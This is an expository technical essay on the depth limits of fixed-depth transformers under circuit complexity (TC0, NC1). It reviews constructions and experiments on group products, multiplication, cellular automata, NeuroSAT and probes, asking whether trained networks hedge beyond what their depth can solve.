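Circuits in TC0 can do a good deal because threshold gates can count. Counting is enough to sort a list, add up a long column of numbers, or handle the wheel with 60 positions. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* interprets the class as the problems that enough parallel processors could solve in constant time. Transformers belong to it because their designers made them highly parallel, which also makes it practical to train them at a massive scale. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore expect similar limits for any other architecture that developers can scale up in the same way.

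The next class up is NC1. Its circuits use gates with at most two inputs, but their depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1, and most complexity theorists believe that some problems in NC1 are not in TC0. Multiplying a list of elements of A5, the group of 60 rotations, and working out whether a logical formula such as "(true or false) and not false" is true are among the hardest problems in NC1. If TC0 circuits could solve either one for inputs of every length, the two classes would be the same. Graph connectivity, which asks whether a route exists between two points in a network, is at least as hard, so TC0 circuits can't solve it either if the classes differ.

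This also explains the difference between A5 and the other group of 60 elements that He and colleagues tested. Unlike A5, that group is solvable, which means that its multiplication breaks down into a fixed number of stages, and threshold gates can handle each stage by counting.

Nobody has proved that TC0 and NC1 differ. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes the separation as widely believed but a fundamental open problem. The AI-generated proofs of 2026 have not settled it. In November, Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, a related statement about circuits that only add and multiply. Lance Fortnow explains in the Computational Complexity blog post *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that ordinary circuits may be much stronger than these algebraic ones, and that the proof offers no technique for separating the traditional classes.

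He and colleagues therefore rely on an unproved assumption when they conclude that no fixed depth beats guessing on long enough lists of A5 rotations. If the assumption were wrong, constant-depth circuits could multiply lists of any length. Transformers still might not be able to, because the 2022 theorem shows only that they are no stronger than the circuits.

### How many layers a given length needs

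Whether a problem is in TC0 depends on all input lengths together, so we can't use it to find the length at which a particular network fails. With unlimited size, depth would hardly matter, since a network could store a table with a row for every possible question. For lists of ten rotations, that table would have 60^10 rows, or about 600 quadrillion.

For a particular network, the more useful question is how many layers are enough for an input of length n. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, answer it for regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise by reading one symbol at a time. The rotation task fits this description because the machine needs only 60 states, one for each orientation of the solid, and each rotation on the list moves it from one state to another.

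A network can combine stretches of such an input without knowing each stretch's starting state. It represents each stretch by a small table that lists the final state for every possible starting state. Two neighbouring tables combine into one of the same size, so merging them in pairs takes about log₂ n rounds.

Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses four layers per round plus five layers of overhead, so a string of n symbols needs 4 × log₂ n + 5 layers, with the logarithm rounded up to a whole number. A transformer with 32 layers can therefore recognise any regular language on strings of up to 64 symbols, and one with 80 layers on strings of up to about 262,000. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000, without the rounding.) Every four extra layers double the maximum length. A second version runs the same block of eight layers repeatedly. It needs more layers in total, but a single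 set of weights works for every length.

A network may do better than these figures guarantee. The formula guarantees only one symbol for eight layers, yet the eight-layer transformers of He and colleagues tracked about 110 rotations. The construction uses much of its depth to work out which positions to combine, and trained networks presumably find ways to do that with fewer layers.

Merrill and Sabharwal also give a construction for graph connectivity, a problem that resembles the trail of boxes except that each point can lead to several others. For every pair of points, the network records whether a route of at most a certain length joins them, and each round of two layers doubles that length. The first layer of a round checks, for every combination of start, midpoint and end, whether routes already found join the start to the midpoint and the midpoint to the end. The second layer checks,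 for each start and end, whether any midpoint worked.

This takes 18 + 2 × log₂ n layers for n points, again rounded up. The limit is 128 points at 32 layers and 2.1 billion at 80 layers, which the paper calls practically unbounded. But the network needs space to store its results for all those combinations, so the construction adds n³ blank tokens to the input. That is about 2 million tokens for 128 points and about 10^28 for 2.1 billion, so space would limit an 80-layer network long before depth did.

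In both problems, the input size a network can handle grows exponentially with its depth d, as 2^O(d). The base of the exponential depends on how much each layer can join, and some constructions for connectivity reach 3^d.

### Chains that resist shortcuts

Doubling works only if a stretch of the computation has a short summary that is valid whatever comes before it. The summary is a single label for the boxes and a table with k entries for a machine with k states. A program with 64 bits of memory has 2^64 possible states, so its table would be far too large. Some programs have structure that allows a shortcut anyway, but there is no general method for finding one.

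Merrill and Sabharwal give examples of problems for which depth of this kind is probably not enough, such as working out the output of a given Boolean circuit and deciding whether a set of rules of the form "if A and B, then C" is consistent. Both can be solved in a manageable number of steps. But if there is any such problem that parallel processing cannot speed up drastically (another unproved assumption, written NC ≠ P), then it cannot drastically speed up these two either, and even a transformer whose depth grew as a power of log n could not solve them for all lengths.

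A network can evaluate a circuit by computing one level of gates in each layer. With this method, each extra layer lets it handle circuits one level deeper. When the task is multiplying a sequence of rotations, a few extra layers double the length it can handle. The boundary between sharp answers and hedges should therefore move outward at very different speeds on different tasks, even within the same series of networks.

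*Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (Yehudai, Amsel and Bruna, 2025) studies questions made up of smaller questions, such as which US state's highest mountain has the lowest elevation. Answering this one takes fifty lookups, but none depends on another, so a network can do them all at once and then compare the results. Asking about some 3,000 counties instead would make the input far longer without adding a level of smaller questions.

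Their main construction uses one layer for each level of sub-questions. The expression (6 + 2) × (4 − 5) has two levels, because the two brackets are independent. The expression 5 × (8 − (9 ÷ (2 − 1))) has only one more number but four levels, because each operation needs the result of the one inside it. But counting levels can overstate the difficulty. Evaluating a logical formula of any shape is in NC1, so a circuit of logarithmic depth can evaluate even a long, deeply nested one by regrouping the work. The best measure of difficulty is the longest chain of dependent steps that remains after the best available regrouping. For most tasks, nobody knows exactly how long that chain is.

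### Wider networks and written steps

A developer who cannot add layers might make the network wider or add blank tokens to its input. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that neither change takes a fixed-depth transformer outside TC0, as long as the width and the number of tokens grow at most polynomially with the input's length. The extra space still helps with parallel work, such as checking all the midpoints in the connectivity problem.

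Their experiments with A5 show that width helps much less than depth in practice. In trained six-layer transformers, each doubling of the width added only about 7 rotations to the longest list the transformers could handle. Adding about five layers instead doubled that length.

A chain of thought adds sequential steps, but a very short one adds little. Merrill and Sabharwal show that if the number of written tokens grows only with log n, the model as a whole stays within TC0. There are then so few possible chains that a circuit can check them all in parallel and find the one the model would have written. With two possible tokens and ten steps, for example, there are 1,024 chains.

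Longer chains are much more powerful. Yehudai and colleagues show that a transformer of constant depth can answer a question with n parts by writing n tokens. More generally, *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* reports that T written steps are enough to simulate any circuit with T gates. This covers circuit evaluation, which even networks of logarithmic depth probably cannot solve. But the model has to write the steps one after another, so a balanced tree of about 1,000 sub-questions takes a shallow network about 1,000 passes, while a deep network needs around ten layers.

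### Looking ahead during a search

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) studies a task that uses both written steps and computation within each pass. The model receives a map of one-way connections between points, called nodes, and has to find a route from a starting node to a target. It uses depth-first search, moving from the current node to an unvisited neighbour and going back the way it came when there is none. The model writes down each node it visits, so each move takes one forward pass.

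Two layers are enough for this basic search. The first layer copies information between adjacent tokens so the network can recognise connections and past moves. In the second layer, one part of the attention mechanism gives a high score to unvisited neighbours, while another gives a lower score to the node the model just came from. The model therefore goes back only when no unvisited neighbour is left. A single layer would need to be far wider to do the same search. On densely connected maps, the amount of information it can deliver to a single position would have to grow with the square of the number of nodes.

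With additional layers, the network can compute where each neighbour leads before it moves. Ma and Sojoudi prove that for every k ≥ 3, weights exist that let a k-layer transformer look ahead 1 + 2^(k−3) steps. This is 3 steps with four layers, 9 with six and 33 with eight. The second layer finds which nodes are one step away, each of the next k − 3 layers doubles that distance, and the last layer chooses the move. If the target is within range through some unvisited neighbour, the model moves to the first such neighbour in a fixed order. Otherwise it follows the basic rule.

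The look-ahead tests only whether the target is within range, not how far away it is, so the model may not take the shortest route. Ma and Sojoudi also point out that this test alone does not guarantee many fewer moves in the worst case. Their construction lets every token receive information from all the others, whereas most language models let each token use only earlier ones.

Even so, the theorem is relevant to the claim about search. An eight-layer network of this kind would compare candidate moves by where they lead and select one in a single forward pass, which fits the description of partial internal search. When the target is out of range, the test cannot distinguish between the neighbours, and the construction takes the first unvisited one. If such a network were trained with log loss to predict which neighbour leads to the target, it would do better to spread its probability over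 all of them.

### What training can find

All these constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Ma and Sojoudi prove that training can find them for the two-layer search, under favourable conditions. They train on a single shape of map, a short path leading to a hub with several dead ends, with the node labels shuffled in every possible way. The example searches visit each dead end in turn and then go back.

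The first layer is fixed in advance. Training starts from carefully chosen weights and changes only those that determine where the second layer attends. It uses gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The probability that the network gives to valid moves then approaches 1 on every map with the same number of nodes, including maps with shapes that never appeared in training. In a test with 16 nodes, the network learned to choose a valid move in all 64,325 search positions from 300 random maps.

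The learning theorem does not cover the look-ahead, so it does not establish whether training would find the doubling method in a deeper network. In Merrill and Sabharwal's experiments, trained transformers needed 4.8 layers for each doubling of the list, close to the four in the theoretical construction, which suggests that they had learned a similar method. But the result with the solvable group shows that a trained network may not use all of its capacity.

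The search task also shows a different reason for a network to spread its probability. At the hub, several dead ends are equally good next moves, but each training example contains only one of them. Ma and Sojoudi note that the training loss therefore cannot reach zero. The best output gives each unvisited dead end the same probability, even though the network has computed everything it needs to make a correct move.

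## Do trained networks solve up to a limit and hedge beyond it?

Claims 1 and 2 are about what training produces, so testing them requires experiments. The group products studied by He and colleagues are a good place to start, because theory predicts the best possible score for each group.

### The ceiling of a task

He et al. define the ceiling of a task as the best average accuracy over its inputs that any constant-depth circuit of polynomial size can reach. Fixed-depth transformers are no stronger than these circuits, so the ceiling applies to them. The definition fixes the depth and the size limit in advance, because a large enough lookup table would raise every ceiling to 1.

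They call tasks "serial" to one of three degrees:

- Inherently serial: no such circuit is right on every input of every length.
- Average-case serial: on long inputs, every such circuit is wrong at least some fixed fraction of the time.
- Maximally serial: on long inputs, no such circuit does noticeably better than guessing.

The degree depends on which inputs are common as well as on the group. Suppose that nearly every list of A5 rotations contains at most three that move the solid, and the rest leave it as it was. A circuit can find those three by counting and then multiply them, so the ceiling is close to 1. The task is still inherently serial because rare lists remain that no such circuit can handle. If all lists are equally likely, the same group gives a maximally serial task. (Both statements assume that the classes TC0 and NC1 differ.)

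Random lists are as hard as the worst ones because it is easy to disguise any list as a random one. Given a list g₁, g₂, …, gₙ, we can pick random rotations h₀, h₁, …, hₙ and replace each gᵢ with hᵢ₋₁⁻¹gᵢhᵢ. The new list looks completely random, but the inner h's cancel when we multiply it out, leaving h₀⁻¹(g₁g₂⋯gₙ)hₙ. Anyone who knows h₀ and hₙ can then recover the original product.

Suppose a constant-depth circuit did slightly better than guessing on random lists. One could make many disguised copies of a hard list, run the circuit on all of them in parallel, and work out the right product from a tally of the answers. This adds only a constant number of layers, so constant-depth circuits could solve every list.

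The argument fails for S5, the group of all 120 ways to reorder five objects. A reordering is odd if it takes an odd number of swaps and even otherwise, and the product of a list of reorderings is odd exactly when the list contains an odd number of odd ones. A circuit can count the odd reorderings and rule out half the answers. The accuracy ceiling for S5 is therefore 1/60, twice that of a blind guess, so the task is average-case serial but not maximally serial.

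### Where small transformers stop

He and colleagues trained transformers with two, four and eight layers and tested each on 10,000 new lists. For each network, they measured how far into a list its accuracy on the running product stayed at or above 90%. On A5, these limits were about 8, 30 and 110 elements, as mentioned earlier. For two and four layers, the limit was about the same whatever the length of the whole list. Accuracy on the final product collapsed at 16 elements with two layers and at 64 with four, and on long enough lists it was no better than chance. We would expect a drop to chance when partial work rules out no answers.

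The eight-layer figure of 110 is less certain. The lists in this comparison ended at 128, too short to show whether a network could go much further. Some networks also trained on lists of 256, but too briefly to learn even the 60-position wheel, which has an easy shortcut. Eight-layer networks trained on lists of 64 got only 88.6% of the final products right, just below the 90% threshold, which is hard to reconcile with a reach of 110.

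The networks that write out their running products solved every list. When He and colleagues replaced those products with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing. A replacement that doesn't depend on the written chain leaves the network with one pass over the question and some padding, so the limit applies again. Networks trained with reinforcement learning also relied on their chain, scoring 71% to 80% with it and 1.4% to 1.9% without it.

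Erasing the chain does not measure how much a network could have learned to do in one pass, though. The chain-trained networks also fell to chance on the wheel, where the ceiling is 1. They had learned to take one written step at a time, which never required the shortcut.

Poor feedback during training can also leave a network unable to answer questions far below its capacity. Networks trained on only the final answer stayed at chance on every group, even for eight rotations of the wheel. So did four-layer networks whose chains recorded every second running product, although four layers should easily be enough to multiply by two more rotations. Claim 1 therefore needs a qualification, because the boundary depends on what the network learned in training as well as on its depth.

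Other tasks show a more gradual decline. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) trained a three-layer transformer on chains of symbolic reasoning. The model answered all three-step questions correctly, but only 46.1% of four-step questions and 25.1% of five-step questions. In the paper's theory, three layers can handle four steps, so training again fell short of what the architecture permits. The number of steps alone does not determine difficulty, since the model was also right about 90% of the time on sequences in a standard form and only about 20% of the time on others.

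A failure that looks like a depth limit may have another cause. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), a six-layer model added two numbers almost perfectly but failed when it had to add as many as nine numbers in one step. Asked for 983 × 43, it wrote correct partial products and then gave 43,992 instead of 42,269. The paper concludes that the sum exceeds what six layers can represent. But constant-depth circuits can add a long column of numbers, so it is at least as likely that the model never learned how.

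### Answers that a network solves in part

A4 × Z5 is the other 60-element group from earlier, in which counting narrows the product down to four candidates. Each element pairs one of the 12 rotations of a regular tetrahedron with one of the five positions of a wheel.

Three lines through the tetrahedron join the midpoints of opposite edges. Any rotation either leaves all three lines in place or moves each onto the next, in one of two directions. These shifts of 0, 1 or 2 places can be added in any order, like positions of a wheel. Adding up the shifts and, separately, the positions of the five-position wheel gives one of 3 × 5 = 15 combinations. Each combination fits four of the 60 elements, because four rotations (doing nothing and a half-turn about each line) leave the lines in place.

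On lists of 64 and 128, the four-layer networks of He and colleagues found the right combination at least 99.9% of the time, but the right element only 25% of the time. The ideal hedge puts 25% on each of the four remaining elements, for an average loss of ln 4 = 1.39 nats. Putting 99% on one of them and dividing the rest among the other three would give an average loss of 4.28 nats, which is worse than ignoring the question.

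Training never found the shallow method for computing the rest of the product. That method splits every tetrahedron rotation into a half-turn (or nothing) and one of three standard turns that do the shifting. Once a network has computed the total shift before each position, it can work out which line each half-turn is about, as seen from the starting orientation. There are three such lines, and half-turns about them give the same result in any order, so a second round of counting gives the rest of the product.

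Results for S5 were less consistent. Of the 30 networks trained on it without a chain, 21 learned to tell whether the product was odd or even, and their accuracy was close to 1/60. Most of the others stayed near 1/120. So runs that differed only in their random starting point could end up with different boundaries. The table compares all four groups. Its last column gives the loss from spreading probability evenly over the answers the network has not ruled out.

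| Group | Elements | Ceiling | Accuracy without a chain on long lists | Loss of the ideal hedge (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60-position wheel | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A4 × Z5 | 60 | 1 | 1/4 | 1.39 |
| S5 | 120 | 1/60 | 1/60 or 1/120, depending on the run | 4.09 or 4.79 |
| A5 | 60 | 1/60 | 1/60 | 4.09 |

Long multiplication is a more familiar example. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer to multiply two four-digit numbers and write the eight digits of the product from right to left. The rightmost digit depends on a single product of two digits. The fourth from the right depends on ten such products, four directly and six through the carry. The network writes each digit in a separate forward pass, but the digits it has already written don't include the carries.

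The network learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one almost at once, and later the third from the right. It never learned the four in between. About 81% of its digits were right, but only about 1% of its complete answers were. If the four digits it learned were always right, the other four must have been right about 62% of the time on average. Guessing would be right only 10% of the time, so the network was using some information about those digits too.

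Bai and colleagues also tracked the log loss for each digit, which tests claim 1 more directly than accuracy does. The loss fell to nearly zero on the digits at the ends, so the network must have been giving nearly all the probability to the correct digit in each of those positions. On the middle digits the loss levelled off well above zero, as it would if the network were hedging.

Two layers are enough to compute these digits. When Bai and colleagues first trained the network with written steps and then gradually removed them, it got every test product right without writing any. Its first layer multiplied pairs of digits and stored the results at earlier positions in the text, and its second layer collected the ones it needed for the next digit. A two-layer network trained without written steps also reached 99% accuracy when it was given an extra training signal for the running sum. *Explaining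 and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) found a similar order of learning when one of the numbers has a single digit. The part of the calculation that spans three digits was the last to improve.

An older study comes closer to showing a hedge. Charton (2023), in *Learning the greatest common divisor*, trained four-layer transformers to find the largest number that divides two given numbers of up to a million. In base 10, a number's last digits show whether it is divisible by 2, 4, 5, 10 and some other numbers. The network learned such tests and answered with the largest common divisor it could detect this way. If the correct answer was 15, it answered 5, and if the correct answer was 21, it answered 1. It could get only 13 of the answers from 1 to 100 right, but it was correct on 84.7% of random pairs because the largest common divisor is usually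 small.

The greatest common divisor of two random numbers is k with probability 6/(π²k²). Among pairs that share no factor of 2 or 5, the answer is therefore 1 about 84% of the time, 3 about 9% of the time and 7 about 2% of the time. A network that can't tell these pairs apart hedges best by giving those probabilities, which makes 1 its top answer.

Charton then trained networks on data in which every answer from 1 to 100 was equally common. This left 40 equally likely answers for the pairs with no common factor of 2 or 5. The network still treated these pairs as one group, but its top answer for them kept changing. After successive rounds of 300,000 training examples, that answer was 1, then 19, 73, 7 and 13. Accuracy on ordinary random pairs fell from 81% to 6% and then to 4%, while the test loss stayed flat.

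The most likely explanation is a near tie between many answers. If 40 answers have almost the same probability, a tiny change in the weights can change which one ranks first, whereas a network that gave 19 a probability of 99% would have to change a great deal to give 73 that probability. In one round the top answers split almost evenly between 11 and 19, which also fits a near tie. Charton reports only the top answers, so the evidence for a hedge is indirect.

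### What the loss reveals

A network's average loss is better evidence about its probabilities than its accuracy is, because overconfidence raises the loss. Finzi and colleagues measured the loss of transformers on elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update at the same time. A fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules, each identified by a number. The transformers had one to nine layers, and their task was to predict what a row of 64 cells would become after 48 steps.

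Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value. After 48 steps the reversals cancel out, so each cell has the value that started 48 places to its left, wrapping around at the end of the row. Predicting a cell takes a single lookup, and the networks quickly learned to predict the whole row.

Rule 30 has no known shortcut of this kind, and the loss stayed where it would be if the networks gave 0 and 1 equal probability in every cell. Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide, and its loss kept falling slowly as the researchers used more computing power. So the same kind of network can solve one task completely, hedge completely on another and improve gradually on a third, even though the tasks look almost identical.

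Networks can learn rule 30 when there are fewer steps. Finzi and colleagues found that transformers reached the lowest possible loss when predicting 8 steps ahead, as did three-layer networks at 4 steps. Networks trained on the same rule therefore give confident answers at 8 steps and even odds at 48. The experiments used rows of different lengths and didn't test the step counts in between, so they don't show where the change happens or how abrupt it is.

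In the 4-step experiment, Finzi and colleagues also hid up to five of the starting cells from the network. With h cells hidden there are 2^h possible starting rows, and the right hedge is an even spread over them, which gives a loss of h bits. The network's loss fell to that value, though the computing power needed to train it grew exponentially with h. The network had to hedge because it lacked data, not because it had too few layers, but the result does show that training can produce the right hedge.

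For rule 54, they also compared networks that predict the row 64 steps ahead directly with networks that write out the row after every fourth step. They judged both by the loss plus the length of the model's description. Direct prediction did better with little computing power and improved gradually, presumably as the networks learned to recognise more of the moving patterns and their collisions. Above a certain amount of computing power, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better, probably because they had learned to apply the rule itself. Writing out fewer intermediate rows gave no advantage.

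Another of their experiments mixes two kinds of question in one input. The network reads a table of transition probabilities for an eight-symbol Markov chain, a process in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. Some rows of the table are hidden. The network then predicts a sequence of 512 symbols that the chain produced. If the row for the current symbol is visible, the network can copy the correct probabilities from the table. If the row is hidden, it has to estimate them from what followed that symbol earlier in the sequence.

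Three-layer transformers learned these two strategies one after the other. Their loss first fell to that of a network that uses the visible rows and otherwise predicts each symbol by its overall frequency. It then fell to the theoretical minimum for using both strategies. A single set of weights can therefore use an exact method where one is available and a good estimate elsewhere, with the right probabilities in both cases. This is close to the "mixed strategy" of claim 1, except that the network estimates because it lacks data, not because it lacks computation.

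### Does the boundary move as networks grow?

On A5, adding layers clearly moves the boundary. Other experiments with small networks give less support to claim 2. Bai and colleagues found that a 12-layer transformer did no better at multiplication than a two-layer one under ordinary training. Charton compared a one-layer network with fewer than 300,000 parameters to a 24-layer network with 714 million. With numbers written in base 30, their accuracies were 93.3% and 93.4%.

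Changing the training data had a much larger effect in that study. When Charton included far more small numbers, the base-10 networks got 48 of the first 100 answers right instead of 13. When large divisors were also made more common, the best networks, which used larger bases, got 91 right. More layers may not help a network that has not learned the method it needs.

A wider network can sometimes make up for having fewer layers. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) studies questions that chain several facts together, such as where a certain person's mother was born. Each link is called a hop. A single-layer transformer can handle any number of hops if it writes down the intermediate answers. Without them, the paper's construction needs either a very wide layer or a longer list of numbers to represent each person or place. That list grows in proportion to the number of relations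 raised to the power of the number of hops. With 16 relations, three hops give 4,096 combinations. The paper's experiments support this trade-off, so a wider network may be able to answer longer chains, but each extra hop requires a much larger increase in size than the last.

Evidence from language models is mixed. He and colleagues gave Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters the A5 task, described in words. With its full chain of thought, the largest model was right 62% of the time on four rotations and 29% on eight. With the chain replaced by filler, no model exceeded 3% at any length, and the largest did no better than the smallest. Two-layer transformers trained for the task can track eight rotations in a single pass, so four should be well within the capacity of these much larger models.

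Without their chains, the models did just as badly on the wheel and on A4 × Z5, where a shortcut exists. The researchers had expected little or no loss on these groups and say they were wrong. The models seem to work through all three kinds of list one step at a time, so they have few other ways to reach the answer without the chain.

Size helped more on a simpler task, in which the models had to count marked items in a text that gets longer as n increases. These are their accuracies with the chain replaced by filler:

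| Model | n = 4 | n = 6 | n = 8 | n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.17 |

The largest model was almost always right at n = 4, while the smallest was right less than half the time. By n = 16, all the models did badly. This is roughly what claim 2 predicts, though with only 200 problems per cell, the smaller differences may be noise.

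He and colleagues also erased the chains of four models on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The models still answered between 13% and 33% of the problems correctly, and the largest model scored highest. Erasing the chain lowered each model's accuracy by between 52 and 60 percentage points, with no clear trend by size. Larger models therefore solved more problems in one pass, but they relied on their chains for about as many problems as smaller models did. The models may have memorised some of the answers they still got right, and they do not all come from the same family, so this is only weak evidence that size moves the boundary.

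A broader measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long people typically take on questions that the model gets right half the time. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates this for models that answer without any chain of thought. The study's announcement on LessWrong (2026) gives a horizon of about three minutes for GPT-5.5 across 43 benchmarks. Horizons doubled every 246 to 387 days, depending on the subject. Ryan Greenblatt's earlier *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (2025) found a horizon of 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on mathematics, with a doubling time of nine months.

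Successive models therefore answer harder questions in one pass, but the reason is unclear. Newer models differ from older ones in training data and methods as well as size, and a minute of human work does not correspond to a fixed number of sequential steps. Greenblatt also found that repeating the problem in the prompt improved performance substantially. Repetition gives a model more room for parallel work but no more layers, so at least some of the failures were not due to a lack of depth. Progress is faster when models can write out their reasoning. Redwood Research cites a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks done that way, and attributes most gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning.

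Direct answers also fail on questions that seem to need very little depth. In *Omanic* (2026), when a model could separately answer every simpler question that made up a combined question, it got the combined question right only about 60% of the time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that without a chain of thought, leading models of the time could look up and add only a few numbers, and even the largest could not multiply two small matrices. Matrix multiplication is mostly parallel work, since each entry is a short sum of products that doesn't depend on the other entries. These failures seem more likely to come from too little training in answering such questions directly than from too few layers.

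### The missing measurement

Most of these studies report only accuracy, which doesn't show whether the networks hedge. A direct test of claim 1 would sort instances by difficulty and measure the entropy of the output probabilities, the average log loss and the calibration at each level.

The transformers of He and colleagues would be ideal for this because they output a probability for each of the 60 elements at every position in a list. If claim 1 is right, a four-layer network on A5 should have an entropy near zero for the first 30 or so positions and close to 4.09 nats after that. A network that kept giving 99% to a single rotation would have low entropy throughout, but its average loss at later positions would be about 8.5 nats. On A4 × Z5, both the entropy and the loss should settle at about 1.39 nats.

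The test would be harder to run on language models. An answer may take several tokens, and differently worded answers may mean the same thing. A model may also be uncertain because it lacks a fact, which more computation would not fix. Checking first that the model can answer each simpler question on its own, as *Omanic* does, would help to distinguish missing facts from missing computation.

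## Can a network tell which questions it has solved?

To hedge only on the questions it has not solved, a network must compute something that differs between those questions and the ones it has solved. Otherwise it has to give every answer the same moderate confidence, which raised the loss by 0.58 nats in the earlier example.

Sometimes the network can check its answer. Suppose it must find the end of a trail of boxes, where each box names the next and the last box names itself. Three layers can follow the trail for up to eight steps, and one more lookup shows whether the network has reached the end.

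In other tasks, the question itself shows how hard it is. If a network has to name the box that comes n steps after A, the number n shows whether three layers are enough. With a list of random rotations, the length of the list shows this.

A network may also have no sign of whether it has solved a question. Charton's base-10 networks could not distinguish pairs of numbers with a common factor of 3 from pairs without one. The confidence of such a network can reflect only how often its usual answer is right across the pairs it cannot distinguish.

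### NeuroSAT

The best-known example of a network that checks its answers comes from logic. In a satisfiability problem, the task is to decide whether a formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. For example, the formula "(a or b or c) and (not-a or not-b or not-c)" is true unless a, b and c all have the same value, so the answer is yes. Each bracketed part is called a clause, and each variable or negated variable in it is called a literal.

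In *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018) trained a network called NeuroSAT to predict whether such formulas are satisfiable. NeuroSAT keeps 128 numbers for each literal and each clause. In each iteration, it first updates each clause's numbers using those of the literals it contains, then updates each literal's numbers using those of the clauses it appears in and of its opposite (not-a, in the case of a). After 26 iterations, the network turns each literal's numbers into a single vote. The average vote determines the network's estimated probability that the formula is satisfiable.

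The network trained with log loss on a single-bit label for each formula, satisfiable or not. The training data included no satisfying assignments, which are choices of values that make a formula true. Surface features were little help because the formulas came in pairs, one satisfiable and one not, that differed only in whether one literal was negated. Formulas with 40 variables contained about a thousand literals, so the two formulas in such a pair were nearly identical.

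On a satisfiable formula, nearly all the votes lean weakly toward "unsatisfiable" for several iterations. A few then switch, and suddenly all of them move to "satisfiable" with very high confidence and stop changing. The literals' numbers then usually form two clusters, one for true literals and one for false ones, and researchers can read a satisfying assignment from them. If the network finds no assignment, the votes keep leaning weakly toward "unsatisfiable" for as long as it runs.

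NeuroSAT correctly classified 85% of new formulas with 40 variables, including 96% of the unsatisfiable ones and 73% of the satisfiable ones. Selsam and colleagues could recover a satisfying assignment for 70% of the satisfiable formulas. Half the formulas were satisfiable, so about 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.96), or 22%, of those that NeuroSAT labelled "unsatisfiable" had a solution. The best hedge after a failed search is therefore a weak "unsatisfiable".

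The asymmetry comes from the problem. The network can confirm that an assignment works by checking, for all the clauses at once, that each contains a true literal. Confirming that no assignment works would require ruling out 2^40 of them, about a trillion, unless the formula contains a small contradiction. Selsam and colleagues also trained the same design on formulas where every unsatisfiable one contained one of three such contradictions, each three to nine clauses long. It classified every test formula correctly and gave "unsatisfiable" with high confidence, probably because it had memorised the three patterns.

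In another variant, the network had to predict for each literal whether some satisfying assignment makes it true. It made reasonable predictions after only a few iterations, with errors in both directions and no sudden switch. The same architecture can therefore produce a sharp boundary on one question and a gradual one on another question about the same formulas.

Unlike a plain fixed-depth network, NeuroSAT uses the same weights in every iteration and can run for more iterations than it did in training. It solved fewer than 10% of satisfiable formulas with 200 variables in 26 iterations, and 25% in four times as many iterations.

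Shoham, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Learning in the Wild*, worked out roughly what procedure NeuroSAT had learned. It first sets each variable to true if it appears more often without a "not" than with one, and to false otherwise. Over about the first 30 iterations, it computes each variable's "support", the number of clauses that only this variable satisfies. Flipping a variable with no support leaves every satisfied clause satisfied. NeuroSAT then mostly flips variables with little support, fewer than two per iteration on average. This resembles WalkSAT, a hand-written method that repeatedly flips a variable from an unsatisfied clause.

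The network's internal values differed between successful and failed runs. In successful runs, 76% of the variables that supported exactly one clause had values in the range that normally encodes this. In failed runs, the figure was 60% when the final assignment was close to a solution and 43% when it was far from one.

A formula's ratio of clauses to variables also helps predict whether a network will solve it. On random satisfiable formulas with 500 to 2,000 variables, NeuroSAT always found a solution when there were at most 3.8 clauses per variable, but only 43% of the time when there were 4.25. A network could use this ratio to judge how much a failed search should lower the probability that a solution exists.

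### Signs of success inside language models

Researchers use probes, simple classifiers that take a language model's internal numbers as input, to test whether those numbers predict the model's success. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, applied probes to models that had read a question but had not yet written anything. They measured how often a probe ranked a question the model would get right above one it would get wrong, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5.

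For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics problems, the probe scored 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a classifier that used only word statistics and 0.61 for question length. The model had therefore computed something about its chances of success that these surface features do not capture. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, however, question length scored higher than the probe in one of the two tests.

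The models in this study could write out their reasoning, so the probe had to predict the result of a computation that had not yet happened. For GPT-OSS-20B, the probe's score fell from 0.78 to 0.64 as the model reasoned for longer, while the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. A more flexible probe still scored 0.76, so the model may have retained much of the information in a form that was harder to extract. The probes were also better at predicting how hard people find a problem than how often the model would solve it.

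*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one such signal works for every kind of question. The researchers trained probes on trivia in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes also worked on questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals, and even on simple sums, but were close to chance on grade-school word problems. This may be because one pass can register whether a name is familiar but has no similar cue for whether a chain of steps will come out right. Lugoloobi and colleagues did better on mathematics by training their probes on it, so there is a signal for mathematics too, but apparently a different one.

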